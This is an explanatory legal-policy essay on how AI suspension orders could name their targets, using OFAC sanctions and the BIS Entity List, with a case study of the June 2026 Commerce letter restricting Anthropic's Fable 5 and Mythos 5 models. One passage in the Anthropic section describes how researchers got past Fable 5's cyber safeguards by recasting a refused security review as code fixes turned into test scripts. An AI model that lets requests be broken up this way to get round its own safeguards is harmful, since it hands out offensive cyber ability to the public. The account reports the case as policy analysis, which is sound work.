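# Naming the target of an AI suspension order: lessons from OFAC sanctions and the BIS Entity List

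## What a suspension order must name, and how sanctions and export lists do it

A suspension order is a binding government instruction to stop training, running or giving access to an AI system, or to stop supplying computing power for it. The order must say whom it binds, and new companies are easy to set up. The law treats each company as a legal person, meaning an individual, company or other body that can hold rights and duties in its own name. An order that names one company therefore leaves a sister company (another company under the same parent) free to continue the work, a buyer free to take over the models, and a reseller free to pass on access to them, unless other wording in the order covers them.

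US officials have faced this problem for decades in economic sanctions and export controls. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers economic sanctions and keeps the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Since February 1997 BIS has also published the Entity List, which names parties to whom suppliers may send items covered by the EAR only with a licence.

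People on both lists have tried to avoid the restrictions by using other companies. According to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), some companies have got round the BIS lists by forming affiliates and trading under the affiliates' names. Mondaq's *OFAC Targets Hizballah Cash Courier Network And Re-designates Hizballah For Service To* reports OFAC's allegation that a Turkish businessman supplied front companies and bank accounts for transfers connected to a branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC).

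An affiliate is a company tied to another by ownership or control, and each rule sets its own test for how strong the tie must be. Parents, subsidiaries and sister companies are all affiliates. A branch office is not an affiliate because it is legally part of the company it belongs to, so BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) treat branches and operating divisions as part of the listed company. A front company acts for a restricted person while hiding that person's role, and it need not share an owner with that person. An intermediary is a reseller, cloud operator, broker or other party between a supplier and the final user. Many intermediaries are honest businesses that don't know who the final user is.

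One company can fit several of these descriptions, and OFAC states which one it relies on. When it sanctioned a network that it accused of buying weapons for the IRGC, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Global Network Procuring Weapons for Iranian Regime* gave a separate ground for each name. Behrouz Namazi was sanctioned for supporting the IRGC. His company, Nika Jet, was sanctioned because he owned or controlled it or because it acted for him. Vanguard Tactical Supply, a Nigerian firm that the Treasury called an intermediary for his efforts, was sanctioned for supporting him. The drafting job looks much the same for a suspension order that covers an AI developer, a subsidiary that holds its chips and a reseller that buys its cloud time.

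### Addressee, target and activity

Suppose a government orders a cloud operator, a company that rents out computing power, to stop serving a developer that is training a model the government considers dangerous. The operator is the addressee, which receives the order and must act on it. The developer is the target, the person whose AI activity the order is meant to stop, and it may never see the order. The activity is the supply of computing power for the training run.

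The order can fail at any of these points even if everyone obeys it. If the developer opens an account with a rival operator, the rival breaks no rule, because the government addressed the order only to the first operator. If a sister company of the developer opens an account with the first operator, that operator can serve it, because the sister company is a different legal person from the target. And if the order forbids supply "for training", the developer can keep its rented machines and use them to run the finished model for paying customers.

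Listing more of the developer's subsidiaries would not bind the rival operator, and binding every cloud operator in the country would not help if none of them recognised the customer. However well the government drafts this order, it cannot reach a developer with its own data centre, because nobody is supplying that developer. Only an instruction to the developer itself would stop the run.

A drafter can also tie the activity to a particular item. The US order of June 2026, for example, concerned two Anthropic models. Naming the item makes it clear what to look for, but raises the question of when a modified or renamed model is still the same one.

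### What an SDN designation does

Designation means officially naming a person as subject to sanctions. OFAC makes most SDN List entries under executive orders, each aimed at a kind of conduct or a country. The State Department can also make designations, and in 2007 it designated the IRGC under the same order on weapons proliferators that the Treasury used against Namazi.

The main consequence is that the person's property is blocked, or frozen. OFAC explains that the owner keeps title but loses the use of the property, and nobody may transfer it, withdraw it or deal in it without OFAC's permission. The freeze covers property that is in the United States or in the possession or control of a US person. "Property" includes money, securities, goods, land, intangible assets, and future or contingent interests. Whoever holds the property must report it within 10 business days. According to Mondaq's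 summary, US persons also may not provide funds, goods or services to a blocked person or for that person's benefit, or receive them from one. Renting out computing time would very likely count as a service.

OFAC's guidance on parcels shows how freezing property differs from refusing to deal. If a blocked person has an interest in a package, the US shipping company must keep it. If the package is only bound for a place under embargo, the company may have to reject it and send it back. If an AI suspension order told a cloud operator only to "stop serving" a developer, the operator could close the account and return the files, including the trained weights (the numbers that make up the model). The developer could then load them onto another operator's machines the same afternoon. Under a blocking rule, the operator would probably have to hold the weights, since they look like an intangible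 asset in its possession.

All US persons must comply with OFAC sanctions. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone physically in the United States, and companies incorporated there, along with their foreign branches. Under some programmes, such as those on Iran and North Korea, the foreign subsidiaries of US persons must also comply. The general ban on dealing does not apply to foreigners with no US connection, but they may not cause a US person to break the sanctions, conspire to do so, or evade the sanctions.

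The freeze stops nearly all dealings within US jurisdiction, with some exceptions. OFAC issues general licences, which anyone who meets the stated conditions may use without applying, and specific licences, which it grants to named applicants case by case. Some programmes also exempt whole categories, including personal communications, humanitarian donations and informational materials. The freeze has less effect outside US jurisdiction, where a designated company can keep operating its own machines if its suppliers have no connection to the United States.

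### What an Entity List entry does

The interagency End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add an entry, but removing or changing one takes a unanimous vote. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* requires the committee to have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The party need not have broken any export rule, but it must be foreign, because the regulation bars BIS from using this power to list a US person.

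The entry then requires other people to get a licence before they export or reexport an item subject to the EAR, or transfer it within a foreign country, if the listed party has a role in the transaction. Many entries cover every item subject to the EAR, while some cover a narrower set. For certain listed parties, the requirement also covers specified goods made outside the United States. Most licence exceptions are unavailable, and BIS usually reviews applications under a presumption of denial.

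A listed party triggers the requirement in any of four roles, and a drafter could borrow the regulations' definitions of them. BIS defines the purchaser, who contracts to buy the item; the intermediate consignee, an agent who takes possession in order to deliver it; the ultimate consignee, the principal party abroad who receives it; and the end-user, who receives and ultimately uses it. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2020) that it included purchasers and intermediate consignees because a listed person in either role might use the transaction to get round the purpose of the listing. So a listed developer cannot avoid the requirement by buying chips for delivery to an unlisted data-centre company.

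These definitions are written for transactions in which an item changes hands. A developer that rents time on another company's chips uses them in the ordinary sense but neither buys nor takes delivery of them, and BIS defines an end-user as someone who also "receives" the item. A suspension order that copied the four roles word for word might therefore fail to cover the most common way of getting computing power.

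An Entity List entry also restricts far less than a sanctions designation does. BIS says a US company may still deal with a listed party, but warns it to be careful. The listing does not forbid buying from the party, and BIS has no jurisdiction over imports. The regulations do not in themselves stop a bank from wiring money to the party, provided the payment has no connection to an unlawful transaction. A US company can also collaborate with a listed university on research that meets the regulations' definition of fundamental research.

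A developer placed on the Entity List can stay in business and keep running the chips it had already lawfully acquired, because the licence requirement applies to shipments, not to the use of machines that have already arrived. The listing affects the developer later, when it wants more chips, spare parts or controlled software. The restrictions are tighter if the chips reached the developer unlawfully, since anyone who finances or services them knowing of the violation also commits one. A control on future supplies may be too slow to stop a training run that will finish in three months.

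OFAC and BIS treat unlisted affiliates differently. OFAC's 50 percent rule blocks any entity in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, even if the entity is not listed. BIS has traditionally not applied a company's listing to its legally separate subsidiaries, parents or sister companies, though an affiliate that acts as an agent, front or shell for the listed party is probably breaking the rules against aiding a violation. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* describes the Affiliates Rule, which BIS adopted in September 2025 and which would extend the restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own by half or more. BIS has suspended the rule until January 10, 2027.

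| | SDN List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Sanctions statutes and executive orders | Export Administration Regulations, chiefly part 744 |
| Persons bound | US persons, plus foreigners who cause violations or evade | Anyone, US or foreign, sending items subject to the EAR |
| Conduct restricted | Nearly all dealings, with property frozen | Unlicensed export, reexport or in-country transfer |
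| Unlisted affiliates | Blocked at 50 percent ownership | Outside the entry while the Affiliates Rule is suspended |

The same person can be on both an OFAC sanctions list and the BIS Entity List, and permission under one does not satisfy the other. Where an Entity List entry requires a BIS licence, the exporter needs it even if OFAC has already authorised the transaction. If licences already exist when a suspension order is issued, the order should specify whether they remain valid.

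### Binding everyone who deals with the target

Both lists identify a target in an entry and place duties on everyone who might do business with it, rather than instructing the target. In the Federal Register (2008), BIS described the Entity List as notice to the public of who the listed parties are, and it words the prohibition in the second person: "you may not, without a license". The equivalent of a suspension order's addressee is whoever holds the goods.

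This suits an order to cut off computing power fairly well. The government does not have to predict which operator the developer will turn to next, because the order already binds that operator. Nor does it need the developer's cooperation, or a court the developer will obey, as long as it can enforce the order against the suppliers. Large training runs depend on hardware that few developers make themselves, so outside suppliers can withhold it.

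Suppliers have to do the work of recognising the target. BIS recommends that exporters routinely screen the parties to a transaction against the Entity List, and it treats a near match on a name or address as a warning sign that calls for detailed checks. OFAC will not certify that a person is off its lists and publishes no "safe list". Banks and large exporters have staff for this work, but a public order would also bind small companies that rent out a few racks of chips and may not have such staff.

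BIS can also use a narrower tool, the is-informed letter, to notify one company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. BIS's regulation allows this where the agency sees an unacceptable risk that a customer is acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed party, or that a particular shipment is meant to evade a listing. BIS can also use the letter against a party that meets the test for listing but is not yet on the list. Two senior officials can give or direct the notice, and they may do so orally if a written version follows within two working days. Because no committee vote is needed first, the letter is a much better tool when a training run is already under way and the supplier is known. But it binds only the company that receives it, so the customer can still buy from another supplier.

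## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to keep two of Anthropic's AI models away from foreigners. BIS could not have put Anthropic on the Entity List, because Anthropic is a US company.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

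Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individually validated licence before it exported, reexported or transferred either model to any country, or gave it to a "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

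Within hours Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. On June 30 he dropped the licence requirement for both models in a third letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

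### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

The June 12 letter was addressed to Anthropic and also targeted it. Lutnick identified the models by product name and defined the forbidden activity by its recipient. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, explains that the EAR's definition of a "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any company or other body not incorporated in the United States. A Canadian in Toronto was a foreign person, and so was a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle, even if she worked for Anthropic.

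Anthropic could not identify these people. An internet address gives a rough location, but the rule depended on citizenship and residence status, which people have no reason to state when they sign up for a chatbot. Many requests also don't come from an individual's account. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that companies build AI models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents, which send requests for whichever employee or contractor is using them. To screen those requests, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' staff. The order took effect immediately, and a mistake could bring criminal penalties.

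Lutnick seems to have expected the result. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi relays a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening, in which Amodei said the order meant that Anthropic couldn't have the model out and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

If so, the letter achieved its purpose indirectly. The licence sentence did not stop Anthropic from serving US citizens inside the United States. A developer that had already checked its users' passports could have complied fully and kept both models running for Americans. The total shutdown depended on Anthropic lacking those records, and a drafter can't assume the next developer will lack them too. A drafter who wants a model taken offline for everyone should write that into the order, provided the government has the power to give such an order to a domestic company.

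### Annex A

The June 26 letter went to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. It removed the requirement for Anthropic to have a licence to supply Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that it covered more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

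Under the first letter, Anthropic had to identify the forbidden people among its users, and it couldn't. Annex A instead exempted a hundred or so organisations, which Anthropic could recognise from its contracts. The exemption covered their foreign employees, so the organisations didn't have to separate their staff by nationality.

The June 12 letter had never forbidden supply to Americans, so a US organisation strictly needed the exemption only for its foreign staff. In practice, the list determined which organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that it was restoring access for the approved group, and on June 30 it was still working with the government to extend access to its other domestic and international partners.

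An allow-list suits a product with a few hundred corporate users better than one with millions of individual users, which may be why Lutnick tried it on Mythos 5 first. It can still leave unclear who is covered. The sentence covers "employees", so a listed bank's foreign contractors may fall outside it, and so may a foreign subsidiary that Annex A doesn't name. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, which let him correct mistakes quickly but meant that no listed organisation could rely on staying on it.

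### Cloud platforms and resellers

Anthropic also sells its models through other companies, whose customers lost Fable 5 as well. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant on June 12, citing Anthropic's announcement. *Duo* (2026), an incident report from the coding platform GitLab, records that users' requests to Fable 5 kept failing until engineers removed the model from the product. The big cloud operators lost access too. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it would re-enable the models on Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

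This suggests that the platforms stopped offering the models because Anthropic had withdrawn them, not because the government had told the platforms to stop. Lutnick wrote only to Anthropic, and his letter bound nobody else. The published accounts mention no letter to Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The government could address the June 12 letter to Anthropic alone because Anthropic was able to cut off everyone downstream. That would not have worked if a cloud operator had held its own copy of the weights and a contract allowing it to keep running them. The operator's lawyers might have told it to stop anyway, but the letter would not have required it to.

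### The authority that Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, and authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

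The first ground is much narrower than the order. Section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's restriction applied equally to British and Chinese users. He also did not say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but they call it unprecedented to base a worldwide licence requirement on this section.

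On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the procedure behind the second ground. They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before it identified the models as an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence the order was based on and what Anthropic would have to do to get it lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

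Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the June order as coming at the end of a 24-hour scramble. By contrast, BIS added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and the hearing.

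### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Under the EAR, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who used Fable 5 sent a prompt and got back an answer, without receiving the model's weights, architecture or source code.

BIS's past statements count against the government here. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release either. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) adds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*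 that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to do so if BIS already had that power.

The government has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, access looks more like a release. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source. It is hard to see why distillation should make model access a release when reverse engineering doesn't make object code one.

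Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that the models' answers may be controlled technology. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model that explained how to build a cyberweapon might be giving out such information. This reply avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular kinds of answer, and he named no controlled item that the answers would help anyone build.

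Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A control on weights would not have restricted ordinary customers, but it would have applied to the foreign employees at Anthropic who handle the weights. It might also have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

Anthropic therefore had a good argument that the letter did not require it to do anything about ordinary customers, but it complied anyway. Few companies would risk prosecution or a long fight with the government to test such an argument, so an order with doubtful authority can still work as long as its recipient prefers to negotiate.

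### Whether the government was right to act

Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and this is the most important fact in the government's favour. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards added, so a serious hole in them could have given the general public Mythos 5's abilities. An official who learned of a hole on Friday had some reason to act before finding out how large it was. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it turned to the export control reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. Kessler told the House that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

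Anthropic objected that the bypass was trivial. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that the same standard, applied across the industry, would halt essentially all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had produced a working demonstration of an attack, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

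Those are Anthropic's own tests, but thezvi quotes a similar account from Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's paper. By her account, the researchers asked Fable 5 to review some code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code and used several manual steps to turn the fixes into test scripts. On the public evidence this was a weak demonstration, but someone might have been able to push the technique further, and the government has not published its own assessment. Anthropic still trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests.

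Many critics cared more about how the government had acted than about how serious the flaw was. Rasser, who takes no side on the technical dispute, objects that Commerce acted on a private report from another company with no independent check and no public written finding. He wants Congress to create an agency that could review an urgent claim in 72 hours and impose a temporary order, which it would have to justify in writing within 30 days. The agency could also choose milder remedies, such as a patch, closer monitoring or narrower access. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* also raises the effect on allies, some of whom were using Mythos to protect critical systems and lost it overnight.

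The order also looked personal to some people. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable cyber abilities. This suspicion may have been unfair to Lutnick. But he named two products and gave no criteria that could be applied to other companies' models, so he could not easily show that he was treating Anthropic like any other company.

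### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers did. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation technology, filed its complaint in the federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion has employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it calls integral to its platform. It asked the judge to vacate the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also signalled it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

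Legion argues that no statute gives Commerce this power. In case the government relies on its emergency economic powers, Legion cites the Berman Amendment, which bars using those powers to control "informational materials." It also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In February, the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in a case where that doctrine was central.

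No ruling or dismissal appears to have become public by early October 2026. The June 30 letter has made the case harder to win because the government can now argue that there is nothing left to decide. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023) recounts a long-running dispute over files for 3-D-printed guns in which the government made the same argument. Once the State Department no longer regulated the export of the files, the government asked the court to dismiss the challenge as moot. Legion could reply that Commerce might send another letter at any time. Kessler gave that reply some support when he told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

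### Gaps in the wording

The order was strongest in how it defined recipients. Because it covered every foreign person, nobody could evade it by setting up a new company in Singapore or passing access through a third country. Officials did not have to list affiliates or trace who owned them. The order also covered Anthropic's own overseas subsidiaries, since they were foreign persons too.

The letter identified the models much less clearly. Harvard Law Review quotes Lutnick as restricting "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", but his sentence about the licence refers only to "the Mythos or Fable models". The longer wording means two products, while the shorter could mean two model families, including later versions. The difference would soon have mattered if the order had stayed in force, because GitHub (2026) announced on September 1, less than twelve weeks after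 the letter, that Claude Fable 5.1 was available to Copilot users.

Neither form clearly covers the same weights under a name without "Mythos" or "Fable" in it. Anthropic was already selling one underlying model as two products, so a third name was plausible. Greenberg Traurig told Anthropic's customers to look for aliases and automatic routing that might still lead to the suspended models, and the government could have written the order to cover these too. It could also have defined the models by their technical features instead of their names. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the features that worry it and publish a temporary classification covering any developer's model that has them. Renaming a model would then not exempt it, but someone would have to test each model to see whether it qualified.

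A transfer to another company would have been harder for the government to deal with. Lutnick's "you" meant Anthropic. A US company is not a foreign person, so on a literal reading Anthropic could have sold the weights to an American buyer without a licence, and the buyer could then have offered the model worldwide. The general rules against evasion might have covered a sale that Anthropic arranged to get around the order, but probably not an ordinary one. If BIS had found out about the sale, it could have sent the buyer a separate letter within days.

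Lutnick also did not restrict development. Under the published wording, Anthropic could keep running both models internally with staff who were US citizens or permanent residents, and those staff could train its next model.

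## Writing the entry: names, aliases, identifiers and addresses

Lutnick did not have to describe Anthropic in his letter of June 12, because he was writing to it. A list entry has to identify its target to readers who don't know it. The most important of these is a compliance clerk at a bank or cloud operator who is checking a customer's sign-up form against the list. She can only compare details that appear in both, so a company number on the form doesn't help her if the entry gives only a name.

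### An SDN entry, field by field

OFAC publishes the SDN List as data files that banks load into screening software. OFAC's guidance on aliases includes the record of a man named Hacene Allane. It begins with a serial number, 8219, followed by his name with the surname first, the word "individual" and the tag "SDGT". Several empty fields follow, and the last field holds his date and place of birth (17 January 1941, El Menea, Algeria) and three aliases: "Abu al-Foutouh", "Boulahia" and "Hassan the Old".

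A clerk first searches for the customer's name. OFAC's online search tool looks for approximate matches, so if she types "Alane" she may still find the entry for Hacene Allane. If her customer is a company, the word "individual" in the entry helps her dismiss the match. If the customer is a person, she relies mainly on the birth details, because a Hacene Allane born in 1985 is almost certainly not the man on the list.

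The programme tag "SDGT" stands for Specially Designated Global Terrorist. The clerk uses it to work out what to do once she has found Allane, not to find him. The search tool covers several OFAC lists, some with much narrower restrictions than a freeze, so OFAC strongly recommends that users pay close attention to the tags. An AI list would need similar tags if it barred some developers from training models and others only from offering them to the public.

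Allane's three aliases are all "weak", OFAC's term for broad or generic names that could produce many false hits in a computer search. OFAC lists them anyway because the targets go by them. Its regulations don't explicitly require any particular screening method. According to SanctionLaw's *OFAC SDN List Screening Clarifications*, OFAC expects companies to use weak aliases to check possible matches they found in some other way, but not to search for them. A bank therefore need not stop every payment that mentions a Boulahia, but if a customer named Allane also calls himself Boulahia, he is probably the man on the list.

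A company's record can also contain former names, tax numbers, business registration numbers and addresses, all of which *OFAC FAQ 5* mentions in its instructions for checking a match. The fuller versions of the data add names in non-Latin scripts. A former name identifies the company in contracts it signed before it renamed itself. A registration number settles most doubtful cases because the registry gives it to only one company. An address is weaker evidence, but it can connect two companies with completely different names.

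Some records also include organisations linked to the listed person. The U.S. Treasury explains in its definitions of the data fields that the remarks may include the names of these organisations, or a statement that the entry covers "all offices worldwide". A link gives the clerk a second name to look for, but it does not designate the linked organisation, so she has to check whether that organisation has its own entry.

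Screening software often flags the wrong person. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* asks companies to do some research by hand first, then call the agency if the name is reasonably close and the customer is in the same area as the listed person. An entry with few details makes that research nearly impossible. A clerk who has only a name and a country can't confirm the match or rule it out, so she must either turn away a customer who may be innocent or risk doing business with the listed person.

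### Zhipu's entry on the Entity List

BIS lists companies in a table with five columns. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large AI models. The Federal Register (2025) gives these details:

| Column | Zhipu's entry |
|---|---|
| Country | China |
| Entity | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd. Aliases: Zhipu AI; Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology Co., Ltd. Address: 10th floor of Building 9, 1 Zhongguancun East Road, Beijing |
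| Licence requirement | All items subject to the EAR |
| Licence review policy | Presumption of denial |
| Federal Register citation | Volume 90, January 16, 2025 |

An exporter can use the country and entity columns to check whether its customer is Zhipu. The licence requirement specifies which goods need a licence, and under the review policy an application will probably fail. The entry does not give BIS's reasons for listing Zhipu, but it cites the notice that does. In that notice, BIS said that Zhipu and its subsidiaries advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

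Zhipu's entry also has no footnote. BIS uses footnotes to extend an entry to certain goods made outside the United States. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) explains that footnote 3 marks Russian and Belarusian military end users and brings them under a special rule on foreign-made products. A supplier who overlooked the footnote could break the law by sending goods that would have been legal to send to a company without the footnote.

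The entry lacks a company registration number and a name in Chinese characters. Zhipu's statement on its listing, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI Not Relying on US Large*, uses the company's Chinese name, 北京智谱华章科技有限公司. A Chinese supplier would probably have that name on file and would have to convert it into Latin letters to compare it with the list. Many different characters share the spellings "zhi" and "pu", so a match in Latin letters could still be a different company.

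In the same rule, BIS listed nine other companies from Zhipu's group, which Zhipu called its subsidiaries in its statement. Three have no "Zhipu" in their names: Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology, Beijing Yuanyin Intelligent Technology and Nanjing Zhihu Information Technology. An exporter could not have told from the parent's entry that they belonged to the group. A name-matching program that allows one wrong letter would connect Zhihu with Zhipu, but it would miss Lingxin and Yuanyin, and it would also flag Zhihu, the large Chinese question-and-answer website.

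The addresses are better evidence here. Four of the ten companies have floors or rooms in Building 9, and two of those share Room 801. If an unlisted company gave Room 801 as its address, BIS would treat that as a red flag, and the exporter would have to check that the customer was neither a listed company under another name nor acting for one.

BIS can amend an entry after publishing it. In a Federal Register rule that took effect in July 2024, it added three aliases to the entry for Tenco Technology Company, bringing the total to seven, and a second address to the entry for Systems of Biological Synthesis, a Russian company. But the End-User Review Committee must be unanimous to change an entry, so a single department can block a new alias for a listed company, even though it could not block a new company's listing on its own. A drafter of an AI list would do better to let a named official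 add aliases and addresses without a vote.

### Huawei and its affiliates

BIS used the same method on a much larger scale against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. On May 16, 2019, it listed Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States. The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) places the affiliates in 26 destinations, including Belgium, Bolivia, Jamaica and Madagascar. In August, BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 46 more, 19 of them under Huawei's existing entry, so one entry can cover many companies. The two rounds put 115 Huawei companies on the list in about three months, and BIS added a third group in August 2020.

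The committee justified the first round in May by finding that the affiliates posed a significant risk "due to their relationship with Huawei" and might act on its behalf. In August it also found reasonable cause to believe that Huawei would use the unlisted affiliates to evade the restrictions (Federal Register, 2019). A government could make the same argument about an AI developer's subsidiary that has never trained a model but owns the chips.

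Naming every affiliate is convenient for suppliers, because an exporter can search for each name without investigating who owns its customer. It is much harder for the government, which has to find every affiliate and prepare a case for listing it. Until an affiliate is listed, it can keep buying, as the 46 companies could between May and August 2019. The target can also register new companies faster than a committee can list them. A rule that covers all affiliates as a class applies to these unlisted companies too, but suppliers then have to trace the ownership themselves.

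### Listing an address

Some shell companies disappear so quickly that BIS gains little by naming them. In its June 2024 rule, BIS explained that owners can easily dissolve a shell company and form it again, because it has no employees, fixed address or business reputation to lose. But a shell company still needs an address for parcels and paperwork. It usually gets one from a firm that sells mailboxes, temporary office space and accounting services to many such companies at once.

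BIS had avoided listing these service firms by name, because their names don't appear on export documents. Instead it listed eight addresses in Hong Kong, as "Address 01" to "Address 08". Any company that uses one of them now needs a licence to receive items on the Commerce Control List, the main US list of sensitive goods, or certain other goods that BIS restricts for Russia. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. If a company at the address has its own entry, that entry applies instead. BIS added three more addresses in August 2024, two in China and one in Turkey (BIS, 2024), and another four in November (BIS, *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024).

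If BIS lists an address, a shell company there that changes its name still needs a licence unless it also moves. BIS also hoped to put pressure on the service firms that rent out such addresses, which risk losing honest clients if they rent to smugglers.

Listing an address also restricts honest tenants. A small importer that rents a desk at Address 03 needs a licence that it probably won't get, although nobody has accused it of anything. BIS said it had verified that the eight addresses were associated with "a significant number of entities" whose activities risked violating the EAR, but that doesn't mean all the tenants were suspect. It also estimated that the new entries would produce no additional licence applications, perhaps because it expected exporters to drop these customers rather than apply on their behalf.

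BIS limited the harm by giving room or unit numbers in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression* (2024), so a tenant on another floor is outside the entry. That precision makes screening harder, though. Address 07 and Address 08 differ only in whether the room number ends in 19 or 20. Address 05 and Address 06 are in the same building, but BIS spelled the street "Fa Yuen" in one and "Fayuen" in the other. Export Compliance Daily's *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* (2024) reports that, within a week of the announcement, industry officials warned the agency of screening problems.

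This would work less well for a data centre, because many operators rent space or computing time in one building to hundreds of customers, and an order against the address would affect all of them. Such an order might be fair if the target occupied the whole site. For a shared site, the order would need to specify the target's room or racks, and the operator would have to help the government identify them.

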